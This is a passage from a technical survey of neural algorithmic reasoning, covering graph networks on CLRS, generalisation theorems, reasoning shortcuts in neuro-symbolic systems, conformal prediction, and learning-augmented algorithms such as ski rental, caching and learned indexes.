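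Most networks for CLRS have three parts. An encoder converts the algorithm's current state into lists of numbers, a processor carries out a round of message passing, and a decoder converts the result into the next state. In *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) added a training objective that encourages the encoder to preserve enough information to reconstruct the current state. This and a better encoder design raised average test accuracy from 83.6% to 88.4%.

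Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026), in *FloydNet*, report an average of 96.6%. Their network stores a list of numbers for every pair of nodes instead of every node. It updates the pair $(i,k)$ by combining $(i,j)$ and $(j,k)$ for every possible node $j$ in between. This follows the pattern of the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds all shortest distances by checking whether a detour through $j$ is shorter. They trained one network per algorithm:

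| Type of algorithm | Number | Accuracy at training size | Accuracy at 64 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Strings | 2 | 100% | 99.7% |
| Geometry | 3 | about 100% | 99.7% |
| Graphs | 12 | about 100% | 98.6% |
| Greedy methods | 2 | 100% | 93.2% |
| Searching and dynamic programming | 6 | 99.5–99.8% | 90–92% |
| Divide and conquer | 1 | 99.9% | 86.2% |

Accuracy still falls with size on about a third of the tasks, even though the larger problems are only four times as big. The scores also count individual entries in the answer, such as one pointer per node. If errors were independent, 98.6% accuracy per node would mean getting only about 41% of 64-node graphs entirely correct.

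Training data made a large difference on one string-matching algorithm, where accuracy was 27% with the benchmark's fixed training set and 99% with unlimited, newly generated problems. The string score in the table is only possible with the unlimited data, so part of FloydNet's lead over other networks may come from data rather than its design. Surprisingly, hints did not help on most tasks, but depth may explain this, because Yu and colleagues compared 8-layer networks with hints to networks of 32 to 80 layers without them. FloydNet also needs a lot of computation, because each layer processes every triple of nodes, which is about 260,000 triples for 64 nodes and 4.1 billion for 1,600.

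### From a finite training set to graphs of any size

A score on graphs of 64 or 1,600 nodes doesn't prove anything about larger graphs. Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, prove that, under certain conditions, a small error on a finite set of training examples limits the error on every graph, whatever its size.

The proof requires a measure of distance between inputs, each of which is a graph with one node singled out. A function is Lipschitz with constant $B$ if moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the output by at most $Bd$. The target algorithm $f^*$ must have a known Lipschitz constant $B^*$. For the trained network $f_\theta$, the developer uses the weights to compute an upper limit $B_\theta$ on the Lipschitz constant. Wittig and colleagues call this limit a certificate.

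The training set must be a cover, which means that every possible input lies within a distance $r$ of one of the $N$ training examples. The training loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N |f_\theta(x_i) - f^*(x_i)| + \eta\,\mathrm{ReLU}(B_\theta - B^*),$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty for a certificate above $B^*$. Suppose training brings this loss below $\varepsilon'$. The error on any single example is then below $N\varepsilon'$, and $B_\theta$ is below $B^* + \varepsilon'/\eta$.

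Now take any input $x$ and a training example $x_i$ within distance $r$ of it. Between $x$ and $x_i$, the network's output changes by at most $B_\theta r$ and the correct answer by at most $B^* r$. Adding up the three possible differences gives

$$|f_\theta(x) - f^*(x)| \le B_\theta r + N\varepsilon' + B^* r.$$

With the invented values $B^* = 2$, $r = 0.02$, $N = 1{,}000$, $\eta = 1$ and $\varepsilon' = 0.00001$, the error is at most about 0.09 on every input. The loss has to be this small because a large error on one example can have little effect on an average over 1,000 examples.

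A finite set can cover graphs of unlimited size because, after a fixed number of rounds $K$, a node's output depends only on nodes at most $K$ edges away, and taking an average or a minimum removes most of the remaining effect of size. For example, in a network that averages its messages, a node whose million neighbours hold 0 and 1 in equal numbers is equivalent to a node with one neighbour of each kind. Wittig and colleagues prove that finite covers exist for networks that use means, minimums, maximums or suitably normalised sums, provided that the input values are bounded.

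This theorem applies to the weights that training produced, rather than only establishing that suitable weights exist. A developer with the right training set can check whether the guarantee holds for a particular network by computing the loss and the certificate. However, Wittig and colleagues generally prove only that a suitable training set exists, and finding one could take a great deal of computation. They also don't prove that gradient training will reach a small enough loss.

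### Which algorithms the theorem covers

The fixed number of rounds matters more for some algorithms than for others. PageRank scores each web page according to the scores of the pages linked to it. Stopping after $K$ rounds causes an error of at most $\xi^K$, where $\xi$ is a constant below 1. With $\xi = 0.85$, 29 rounds bring this error below 0.01 on a graph of any size, so a network that learns 29 rounds has nearly learned the whole algorithm.

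By contrast, $K$ rounds of Bellman–Ford find only routes with at most $K$ edges. A network trained to run three rounds can be accurate on a graph with a million nodes and still miss every shortest route with four edges. The theorem also covers problems that can be rewritten as shortest-path problems, such as choosing the most valuable set of items a knapsack can carry. There, the number of items must be bounded, but the knapsack's capacity can be arbitrarily large.

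Standard graph networks can't compute the total weight of a minimum spanning tree, the lightest set of edges that connects all the nodes. For example, suppose six nodes have an edge between every pair, and six of the edges have weight 1 while the others have weight 10. If the light edges form a hexagon, five of them connect all the nodes, for a total weight of 5. If they form two separate triangles, the tree needs four light edges and one heavy one, for a total of 14. In both graphs, every node has two light edges and three heavy ones. If all nodes start with the same numbers, they therefore all have the same numbers after each round, and the network gives the same output for both graphs however it is trained.

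The same problem affects shortest paths if the source is unmarked. Wittig and colleagues prove that networks able to mark individual nodes overcome both limitations. In their shortest-path experiments, errors were about 0.003 with a marked source and at least 0.8 without one.

With unnormalised sums, a node can count its neighbours by adding 1 for each, and this count has no upper limit. Under any distance measure that makes the count Lipschitz, infinitely many graphs are well apart from one another, so no finite set can cover them all. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, but this doesn't prove that training will fail.

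### Shortest paths from a handful of examples

For Bellman–Ford, Wittig and colleagues specify the training set exactly. A network with $K$ layers that takes minimums needs only $K + 1$ training examples, each a simple path, to learn $K$ rounds of the algorithm. The loss includes a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. If training brings the loss within $\varepsilon$ of its lowest possible value, for some $\varepsilon$ below ½, the network's answer for a distance $x$ is wrong by at most $\varepsilon(x+1)$ on every graph. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a distance of 50, the error is at most 5.1.

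This extends a 2025 result by Nerem and colleagues, which covered only Bellman–Ford, needed more training examples and penalised the number of non-zero weights. That number jumps when a weight reaches zero, so gradient training can't minimise it directly. In exchange, Wittig and colleagues restrict the network more tightly, for example by requiring exactly one layer per round. Their penalty and the edge lengths in their training paths also grow exponentially with $K$, which may make the method impractical for many rounds. They tested it with two and three rounds, and the error did not increase from graphs of 64 nodes to graphs of 1,024.

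Neither result proves that ordinary training will get close enough to the lowest possible loss. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues, 2026) proves that training succeeds in an idealised setting. The networks are infinitely wide, so one can calculate the outcome of gradient training without running it.

The networks train on individual instructions rather than on graphs. Each node's state is a string of bits divided into blocks, and each instruction gives the right output for one setting of a block. After training, the system averages the outputs of many copies of the network that started from different random weights, and converts the average to zeros and ones before the nodes exchange messages. This removes small errors in every round, as rounding the carry did in the adding network.

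Adding up message bits from several neighbours would mix them, so each node writes only to its own numbered slot, and no two nodes within two edges of each other may share a slot. If every node has at most $D$ neighbours, at most $D^2$ other nodes are within two edges, so $D^2 + 1$ slots are enough.

With high probability, the resulting system makes no errors. The theorem covers breadth-first search, depth-first search, Bellman–Ford and any other algorithm in which nodes repeatedly exchange messages with their neighbours, as long as the number of neighbours and the memory per node are bounded. The number of copies needed grows only logarithmically with the number of nodes and rounds. But a fixed memory limits the distances that a node can store. People also have to supply the algorithm as a list of instructions, as they did for most of the step-by-step systems in the last section.

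### An approximation guarantee that training doesn't preserve

He and Vitercik applied alignment to NP-hard problems. Their general problem is hitting set, where the goal is to choose items at the lowest total cost so that every group in a given list contains at least one of them. Placing cameras at junctions is an example in which the two ends of each street form a group. The scheme of rising payments described for the cameras also works for hitting set, and gives a solution whose cost is at most $\alpha$ times the optimum, where $\alpha$ is the size of the largest group.

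Their network has one node for each item and one for each group. Each group takes a minimum over its items, which corresponds to working out how far its payment can rise. Each item sums the messages from its groups, which corresponds to adding up the payments towards its price. They prove that suitable weights exist for an eight-layer network of this kind, and conclude from this that the design inherits the factor $\alpha$.

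Their test results show that training did not find these weights. They trained networks on 16-node graphs and divided the cost of the network's answer by the cost of the algorithm's, so an exact copy of the algorithm would score 1 at every graph size. For the hitting set problem, networks trained only to imitate the algorithm averaged 1.002 on 16-node graphs but 1.053 on 1,024-node graphs.

He and Vitercik also trained networks on optimal solutions to small problems, deliberately moving them away from the algorithm. This worked well for vertex cover, where the network's answers had about 4% less total weight than the algorithm's on 1,024-node graphs. For hitting set, they had 3.5% less weight at 128 nodes but 2.7% more at 1,024. The proof of the factor $\alpha$ no longer applies once the network departs from the algorithm, but a user who needs the factor could also run the original algorithm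 and keep the answer with the lower weight.

### Perfect hints and wrong searches

A network can get every intermediate step right on its training data without having learned the algorithm. In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (October 2026), Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi studied breadth-first search on the SALSA-CLRS training distribution. The hint at each step is the set of nodes the search has reached so far. A node should join this set one step after its first neighbour does.

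They trained the same network 23 times from different random starting weights. Its inputs included each node's number of neighbours, and it carried a hidden state from step to step. They tested it on chains of 64 tightly connected clusters with 16 nodes each, where the search takes about 77 steps on average. Six of the 23 networks failed, although all six had reproduced every hint at every step on all 6,000 training graphs. One of them was exact until step 16, when it began to mark nodes the search had not yet reached. By step 17 it had marked the entire graph.

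The training hints couldn't expose this fault because the training graphs were too shallow. In 99% of them, the search reaches every node within five steps, so a hidden state that slowly drifts towards "reached" still agrees with the hints. CoinRun's training levels similarly failed to distinguish the intended behaviour from a faulty one.

Several experiments traced the drift to the number of neighbours each node has. The six networks made no such errors on mazes more than 400 steps deep, where nodes have about two neighbours. In the clusters, nodes have 15 or more, which is very rare in the training graphs. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi replaced the neighbour-count input with a typical value, without changing the weights, all six networks became exact. Raising the input made the failure come sooner. In one network, raising it from the equivalent of about 13 neighbours to 24 moved the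 first error from step 48 to step 2. Clearing the hidden state every four steps repaired five of the six networks.

They also retrained the network in several ways, again 23 times each:

| Version | Networks correct on the deep, dense graphs |
|---|---|
| Original | 17 of 23 |
| 200 dense graphs added to the training data | 23 of 23 |
| No neighbour count as input | 23 of 23 |
| No neighbour count, sums instead of averages | 8 of 23 |
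| Hidden state cleared at every step | 23 of 23 |

Breadth-first search doesn't need the number of neighbours, so removing that input is the simplest remedy. The result for sums fits Wittig and colleagues' theorem, because a sum also grows with the number of neighbours. Clearing the hidden state fixed the errors on deep graphs, but that version still got about 31% of nodes wrong on shallow random graphs with 800 nodes, because the unusual neighbour counts also cause errors within a single step. The discrete-state reasoners in the last section limit such drift by design.

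Success in all 23 attempts is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12% at 95% confidence. None of these networks meets the conditions of Wittig and colleagues' theorem, because the number of rounds grows with the graph and the training graphs were not chosen as a cover.

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi found similar failures in two of the benchmark's own designs, which don't receive the number of neighbours. Among the networks that had learned the task on small graphs, three of the seven with one design and one of the ten with the other marked nodes too early on the deep graphs. Each of these four networks started making errors at nearly the same step on sparse mazes as on dense clusters, so unusual neighbour counts don't explain the errors. One of the four also failed on the benchmark's 1,600-node test set, starting at step 18 or 19 in 199 of the 200 graphs examined. The cause is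 still unknown.

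## Neural perception feeding a symbolic solver

The graph networks in the last section received graphs and numbers that someone had already prepared. If the input is a photograph or text, the facts an algorithm needs must first be extracted. In one hybrid design, a neural network turns the raw input into symbols, such as digits or the statement "there is a pedestrian", and a solver or logic program works out the answer from them.

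The solver guarantees a correct answer if the network gives it the correct symbols. Suppose a network reads a photographed Sudoku with 30 given digits and passes them to a provably correct solver. Suppose also that the network always recognises empty squares and that its errors on the digits are independent. If it is 99% accurate on each digit, the probability that it reads all 30 correctly is $0.99^{30}$, or about 74%. At 99.9% per digit, the probability is about 97%.

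The solver can detect some of the errors. If the network misreads one digit and the other 29 are enough to determine the solution, the wrong digit contradicts that solution, and the solver reports that the puzzle is impossible. If the other 29 allow several solutions, the wrong digit may fit one of them. The solver then returns a grid that obeys the rules of Sudoku but solves a different puzzle.

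### Learning digits from their sums

A developer can train the network on labelled symbols and attach the solver afterwards. But labelling every symbol is expensive, so researchers often train the network through the solver, using labels only for the final answers. DeepProbLog is a programming language for this kind of training (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*). It extends ProbLog, a logic language in which facts can have probabilities, by letting a neural network supply some of those probabilities.

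The main example is a pair of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. The program has two lines. The first uses the network to assign each picture a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The second defines the sum of two pictures as the sum of the digits they show.

Suppose the network gives the first picture a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1, and gives the second picture 0.2 and 0.6. The sum is 1 if the digits are 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, so its probability is

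$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.50.$$

If the label is 1, training adjusts the weights to raise this figure. A small increase in the first picture's probability of being a 0 raises the figure by 0.6 times as much, while the same increase in its probability of being a 1 raises it by only 0.2 times as much. Training therefore pushes the network towards reading the first picture as a 0 and, by the same reasoning, the second as a 1. Over many pairs, the network learns to recognise digits that nobody has labelled.

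Manhaeve and colleagues compared this with an ordinary network that predicts the sum directly:

| Training pairs | DeepProbLog | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| 3,000 | 92.2% | 78.3% |
| 300 | 67.2% | 23.6% |

DeepProbLog's network only has to tell ten digits apart, while the ordinary network has to learn the sums of 100 pairs of digits. With the same trained network and a program changed to add two-digit numbers, DeepProbLog got 93.4% of the sums right, close to the 95.2% of a version trained on 15,000 two-digit sums.

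The program's rule for addition works for numbers of any length, but errors in reading the digits accumulate as the numbers get longer. An accuracy of 97.2% on two pictures implies about 98.6% per picture, if errors are independent and never cancel out. At that rate, the program would get 94.5% of two-digit sums right, since each has four pictures, which is slightly above the measured figure. For two 50-digit numbers, it would get about 24% of sums right.

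### Penalties and built-in constraints

DeepProbLog applies its rules every time it computes an answer. A semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the rules only in training. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for any probability that the network gives to forbidden combinations of symbols:

$$\text{penalty} = -\ln \sum_{c\ \text{obeys the rules}} p(c \mid x),$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the combination $c$ for the input $x$.

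The statements "it contains a 1" and "it contains a 2" can't both be true of the same Sudoku square. If the network gives them independent probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the forbidden combination has a probability of 0.42. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.58, and the penalty is $-\ln 0.58$, or about 0.54. Training reduces the penalty on the training examples, but nothing checks the rule afterwards. If the network gives these same probabilities for a new photograph and the program accepts every statement above 0.5, it will report both digits in one square. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a penalty of exactly zero in training might not carry over to new inputs.

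The alternative is to build the rule into the output layer. In the simplest version, the layer sets the probability of the forbidden combination to zero and divides the others by 0.58 so that they add up to 1 again:

| Contents of the square | Network alone | With the rule built in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 2 only | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Neither | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0 |

The output now satisfies the rule for every input, including out-of-distribution ones. But if the square contains a 2, the most likely output, "1 only", is still wrong.

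Semantic probabilistic layers do this for large sets of rules. Listing every combination would take too long, so a program first compiles the rules into a circuit that gives every forbidden combination a probability of zero. The network sets the circuit's remaining probabilities for each input. The circuit can grow exponentially with the number of statements and rules, but it only has to be compiled once. Finding the most likely permitted combination then takes time proportional to the circuit's size. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) uses such a circuit in an agent that plays Sudoku from images and rules out moves that conflict with the most likely permitted combination. The paper reports far fewer rule violations during training, but some remain, as one would expect, because a description can be consistent and still not match the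 image.

With a semantic loss, the developer can discard the circuit after training, which saves memory. If invalid outputs are unacceptable, the built-in layer is the better choice because its guarantee doesn't depend on how well training went.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Training through a solver can also teach the network the wrong symbols. Manhaeve and colleagues gave DeepProbLog three unlabelled pictures, the third showing the sum of the first two. The network soon read every picture as 0, which satisfies the rule because 0 + 0 = 0. They then added a loss term that favours a mix of digits. At a weight of 2, the network still read every picture as 0. At 4 it sometimes learned the right digits, and at 8 it always did.

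A reasoning shortcut is a wrong reading of the symbols that still produces correct answers. Marconato and colleagues illustrate it with a car that must stop if its camera shows a pedestrian or a red light. If the only training labels are "stop" and "go", the network can classify every pedestrian as a red light and the car will still stop whenever it should. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the right and wrong readings lead to the same action in every scene.

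The error becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network with different rules. For example, an ambulance allowed to cross red lights in an emergency would drive at pedestrians if its network mistook them for red lights. A formal proof that the car stops whenever the network reports a pedestrian also gives little assurance that it will stop for real pedestrians if the network misidentifies them.

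Manhaeve and colleagues measured how often this happens in a small task. Each image showed two coins, and its label said only whether they showed the same side or different sides. Two networks had to learn to report heads or tails, one for each coin. Some runs also had a few extra examples that gave the side of one coin. The researchers trained the system 100 times in each setting:

| Extra labelled examples | Intended symbols | Other symbols, right answers | Task not solved |
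|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| 5 | 40% | 21% | 39% |
| 10 | 92% | 1% | 7% |
| 20 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

Without extra labels, only a quarter of the successful runs learned the intended symbols. The researchers had expected this, because swapping heads with tails, swapping the two coins, or doing both gives three other solutions that are as good as the intended one.

### Counting the shortcuts

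For small tasks, one can count the possible shortcuts. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, the pairs (0,0) and (1,1) both mean "same", so a network that reads both coins together can report either pair when it sees either one. The same is true of (0,1) and (1,0), which mean "different". This gives $2^4 = 16$ readings that always produce the right answer, 15 of which are shortcuts. If the same network reads each coin separately, the only remaining shortcut is to swap 0 and 1.

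The number of shortcuts grows quickly when many combinations lead to the same answer. In a version of the driving task that adds green lights, the car may go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. The other seven of the eight combinations mean "stop", so $7^7$, or 823,543, readings produce the right action, and all but one are shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues show that the main ways of combining a network with logic all share these shortcuts, so switching from a penalty to a built-in layer doesn't remove them.

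Digit addition has no shortcuts if the same network reads each picture separately and the training data include every pair of digits. Two pictures of a 4 must add up to 8, so if the network reads every 4 as the same digit, that digit must be 4. The same holds for every other digit. This helps explain why DeepProbLog learned the right digits in the first experiment. But if the training data contained only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the network could read 4, 5, 3 and 2 as 3, 6, 1 and 4 and still get both sums right.

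*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, and shows that checking only for swaps of two symbols can miss some shortcuts. For example, suppose the label is the last digit of $a - b + 10$. If the network reads every digit as one higher, and 9 as 0, all the labels stay the same, even though swapping any two digits would change some of them.

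If a task has no shortcuts, a system like DeepProbLog that fits the labels perfectly on unlimited data must also read the symbols correctly. This theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a fit. For limited data, Marconato and colleagues describe a 2023 result by Kaifu Wang and colleagues on tasks in which one network reads $k$ inputs separately. If repeating a different symbol $k$ times always gives a different answer, as in digit addition, the error rate on symbols is at most proportional to the $k$-th root of the error rate on answers. For sums of two digits, reducing the error rate on sums by a factor of 100 lowers the upper bound on the digit error rate by only a factor of ten.

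### Ways to prevent shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols, and sometimes a few labels are enough. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) evaluates a design that classifies inputs by comparing them with labelled prototypes. With one labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's F1 score on the concepts, which penalises both missed and false detections, rose from 4% to 96% on a digit task and from 25% to 94% on a task with patterns of coloured shapes. The method's theory assumes that inputs showing the same concept lie close together in the network's internal representation, which is more plausible for tidy digits than for street scenes.

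Other remedies include adding rules that distinguish the symbols, training on several tasks that use the same symbols, and having the network process each object separately. For the car, a second task in which pedestrians and red lights require different actions would separate the two. Developers can also train several networks that all give correct answers but differ in their symbols. If one detects a pedestrian where another detects a red light, the disagreement shows which symbols the labels leave undetermined.

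None of these methods works for every task. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses the limits of two of them, labelling symbols and requiring the network to reconstruct its input from the symbols. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) conclude from their theory and experiments that shortcuts are difficult to handle. A developer who needs the symbols to be right should therefore test them directly on labelled examples, since a network can give accurate answers while using a shortcut.

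### Prediction sets instead of single symbols

Even a network without shortcuts misreads some inputs. Nobody has a formal specification of which pixels show a pedestrian, so evidence about these errors has to come from data. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, uses such data to build sets of possible symbols that contain the right one with a chosen probability.

Suppose a developer has 999 labelled pictures of digits that were not used in training. The developer scores each picture as 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct digit, so a high score means the network did badly. The 990th lowest score becomes the threshold. For a new picture, the system computes this score for each of the ten digits and returns every digit that scores no higher than the threshold. A clear picture might give {7}, and an unclear one {1, 7}.

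If the new picture comes from the same process as the other 999, the score of its correct digit is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 scores. It therefore has at least a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990, in which case the set contains the correct digit. This holds for any network, but one that had learned a shortcut would give the correct digits low probabilities, so its sets would become large.

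For a Sudoku, all 30 sets must contain the correct digit. The developer can treat each photograph as one example and use the score of its worst-read digit. A 99% guarantee then requires at least 99 labelled photographs, and the errors within a photograph needn't be independent. The solver finds every completed grid that fits the sets. If every set contains the correct digit, the true solution is among these grids, so the system returns a single, wrong solution for at most 1% of photographs. When several grids fit, it can ask for a better picture.

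This bound is statistical, so it holds only on average over photographs like those used to set the threshold. It also requires correct labels for the symbols, which training through a solver was meant to make unnecessary.

### Perception contracts

A contract for a perception network states what should be true of the network's output, and under what conditions. If a car uses a camera to estimate its distance to an obstacle, the contract might require the estimate to be within 2 metres of the true distance in daylight with a clean lens. Engineers can then verify the rest of the system for every estimate that the contract allows. For example, if the car needs 20 metres to stop, it can safely start braking when the estimate falls to 22 metres, ignoring the distance it travels between camera images.

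Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend such contracts but stress that they are not formal guarantees in themselves. Showing that the network meets its contract requires images from the whole range of assumed conditions, together with true distances from a more reliable instrument. No finite sample can prove that the error never exceeds 2 metres, but conformal prediction can give an error margin that holds for, say, 99% of images.

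Zheng and colleagues mention recent work in which the margin depends on the state of the system, so it could be wider for distant obstacles than for near ones. A separate guarantee for each distance range requires enough data from that range. Zheng and colleagues also recommend that the network output "unknown" when the assumptions fail or its uncertainty is too high, so that the rest of the system can respond. This only helps if the failed assumption can be detected, which is easier for poor light than for an unfamiliar kind of obstacle.

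A margin that holds for 99% of images still allows about ten violations in a drive with 1,000 images. To cover a whole drive, the developer can treat each drive as one example, as in the bounds for robots in random rooms, and use the largest error in that drive as its score. The calibration drives must use the same controller as the finished car, since the controller affects which images the camera records.

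## Classical algorithms that take learned predictions

A classical algorithm that takes learned predictions receives its exact input and uses a neural network only for a guess that might help, such as where an item probably is in a sorted list. Researchers prove what the algorithm achieves for every possible guess. The proof makes no assumption about the network's weights, so it still holds after someone retrains or replaces the network. This design is safer than one where the network supplies the input itself. For example, a system that reads a Sudoku from a photograph can solve the wrong puzzle if the network misreads the photograph.

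The survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to measure an algorithm that uses learned predictions. All three use the competitive ratio, which is the algorithm's cost divided by the cost of the best plan in hindsight. Consistency is the worst ratio when the prediction is exactly right, and robustness is the worst ratio for any prediction. Smoothness is an upper bound on the ratio that rises with the prediction error. Such a bound doesn't guarantee that robustness is finite, because it may rise without limit.

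### Searching from a predicted position

Binary search needs up to 20 comparisons to find an item in a sorted list of a million. *Algorithms with Predictions* (Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii, 2020) describes a search that starts at a predicted position. The first comparison shows whether the item lies to the left or right. The algorithm then checks the positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on places away in that direction until it passes the item, and finishes with a binary search between the last two positions it checked.

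If the prediction is 100 places off, the algorithm makes one comparison at the start, seven more to reach 128 places away and up to six to search between 64 and 128, so at most 14 in all. At an error of 1,000 places the total is 20, the same as for binary search. In general, an error of $\eta$ places takes about $2\log_2 \eta$ comparisons. Since the error can't exceed the length of the list, the worst prediction roughly doubles the number of comparisons binary search makes, to about 40. The answer is right however bad the prediction is, because correctness depends only on the list being sorted.

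A single position is a poor prediction if the item could be in either of two distant places. *Binary Search with Distributional Predictions* (2024) therefore uses a predicted probability for every position. According to Zhao and colleagues, the average number of comparisons is at most proportional to $H + \log \eta$ when $\eta$ is at least 1. $H$ is the entropy of the true distribution (1 bit for two equally likely places), and $\eta$ measures how far the predicted distribution is from the true one. *Tree Search With Predictions* (2026) extends the single-position method from lists to trees.

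### Renting or buying skis

A bad prediction can do more damage when the algorithm makes decisions it can't undo. The standard example is ski rental. Skis cost 1 unit a day to rent or 100 to buy, and the skier doesn't know how many days she will ski. The same problem arises for a company that can rent cloud servers or buy its own.

Suppose a skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, and doesn't know how many days she will ski. Without a prediction, she can rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. She then pays at most 199 when the best plan costs 100, a ratio of just under 2, and no deterministic rule can guarantee a lower ratio. If she trusts a prediction blindly, her loss has no limit. Given a prediction of 60 days, she would rent throughout, and if she skied for 1,000 days she would pay 1,000 instead of 100.

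Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper, limit this loss with a trust parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Smaller values mean more trust. If the prediction is at least 100 days, the skier buys on day $100\lambda$, and otherwise on day $100/\lambda$. For $\lambda = 0.5$, those are days 50 and 200:

| Predicted days | Actual days | Skier pays | Best plan costs | Ratio |
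|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| 150 | 50 | 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| 60 | 200 | 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

The second and fourth rows are the worst cases, in which the season ends on the day she buys. In general, the rule has a consistency of $1+\lambda$ and a robustness of $1+1/\lambda$, which gives 1.5 and 3 here. For a prediction error of $\eta$ days and a best cost of OPT, the ratio is also at most

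$$1 + \lambda + \frac{\eta}{(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{OPT}}.$$

Choosing the purchase day at random improves both figures, provided that the cost is averaged over the random choice and the length of the season doesn't depend on that choice. For the same $\lambda$, Kumar and colleagues prove a consistency of about 1.27 and a robustness of about 2.61. The formula in their conference paper gave 2.58 for the robustness, but they later corrected it.

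### Why robustness costs consistency

Suppose the prediction is 1,000 days. Without randomness, any rule then comes down to a day $d$ on which to buy. If $d$ is at most 100, the ratio is

$$1 + \frac{d-1}{100} \ \text{ if the prediction is right}, \qquad 1 + \frac{99}{d} \ \text{ if the season ends on day } d.$$

Buying on day 10 gives ratios of 1.09 and 10.9, and buying on day 100 gives 1.99 for both. Waiting beyond day 100 makes both ratios worse. Buying early is close to the best plan if the season is long and very wasteful if it is short, and the skier must decide before she knows which it is. Li, Christianson and Li (2025), in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, credit Wei and Zhang with proving that Kumar and colleagues' rules achieve the best possible trade-off, with and without randomness.

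*Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (Bibbens, Lechowicz and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar argument for buying electricity. It constructs two price sequences that begin identically and come with the same advice to buy early. In one, prices then rise, so an algorithm with good consistency must already have bought at least half of what it needs. In the other, prices fall, so those early purchases were a mistake.

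### Caching

A computer keeps some of its data in a small, fast memory called a cache. When a program requests a page of data that isn't in the cache (a "miss"), the computer fetches it from slow memory and has to evict another page to make room. The best plan in hindsight is to evict the page whose next request is furthest in the future, and a neural network can predict when those requests will come.

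Always following the predictions is optimal if they are right, but a single error can cause many unnecessary misses. For example, a cache with two slots might receive the requests a, b, c, b, c and so on. If the network wrongly predicts that page a will be requested again immediately, the algorithm never evicts a. Pages b and c then keep evicting each other from the other slot, and 1,000 requests cause 1,000 misses. The best plan evicts a when c first arrives and has only three misses.

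A caching algorithm can be optimal when predictions are perfect and still limit its losses when they are wrong. Zhao and colleagues describe Guard, which Peng Chen and colleagues published in 2025. It adds protective rules to an existing prediction-based method, keeps its consistency of 1, and gives it a robustness of $2H_{k-1} + 2$ for a cache with $k$ slots, where $H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k$. For 100 slots this is about 12.4. That is a weaker guarantee than the ratio of about 5.2 for the best randomised algorithm without predictions, but no algorithm without randomness or predictions can guarantee less than 100. Wrong predictions may do less harm in caching than in ski rental because reloading a wrongly evicted page takes only one miss.

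The theorem applies only if the method satisfies certain conditions. Peng Chen and colleagues prove that two learned caching systems, LRB and Parrot, satisfy them. Neither system had a worst-case guarantee of its own. A wrong prediction never makes a cache return the wrong data, so the guarantee only has to cover speed.

### Learned indexes and Bloom filters

A database index finds the position of a key, such as a customer number, in a sorted table. A learned index predicts the position with a fitted model and then searches nearby. Unlike the skier, the builder of the index has all the keys in advance and can measure the model's error on each one. If the largest error is 64 places, the final search covers at most 129 positions and takes at most eight comparisons.

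The PGM-index, one of the systems in Zhao and colleagues' survey, models the data with the fewest straight-line segments that keep the error within a chosen limit $\epsilon$. It needs at most $n/(2\epsilon)$ segments for $n$ keys, or 7,812 for a million keys and a limit of 64. With that many segments, a binary search for the right segment would take 13 comparisons and the final search another eight. The total of 21 is no better than ordinary binary search. If the keys are regular enough for 50 segments, the total falls to 14. The proof therefore guarantees a correct lookup within a known range, but the speed-up depends on the data.

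This error limit covers only the keys in the index when it was built or last updated. If the model is a neural network, covering keys that aren't in the table would also require a proof for the gaps between stored keys, which is a task for verifiers like those used on ACAS Xu. ALEX, another learned index, adapts its layout as keys arrive. It always returns correct results, but the evidence for its speed comes from measurements, and benchmarks of updatable indexes show that performance varies with the data and the pattern of insertions.

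A Bloom filter stores a set in very little memory and is used to test whether an item belongs to it. Adding an item to the set turns on several bits in an array, at positions computed from the item, and the filter accepts an item if all the bits at its positions are on. It therefore never rejects a member, but sometimes accepts an item from outside the set. With ten bits of memory per member and seven positions per item, it wrongly accepts about 0.8% of outside items.

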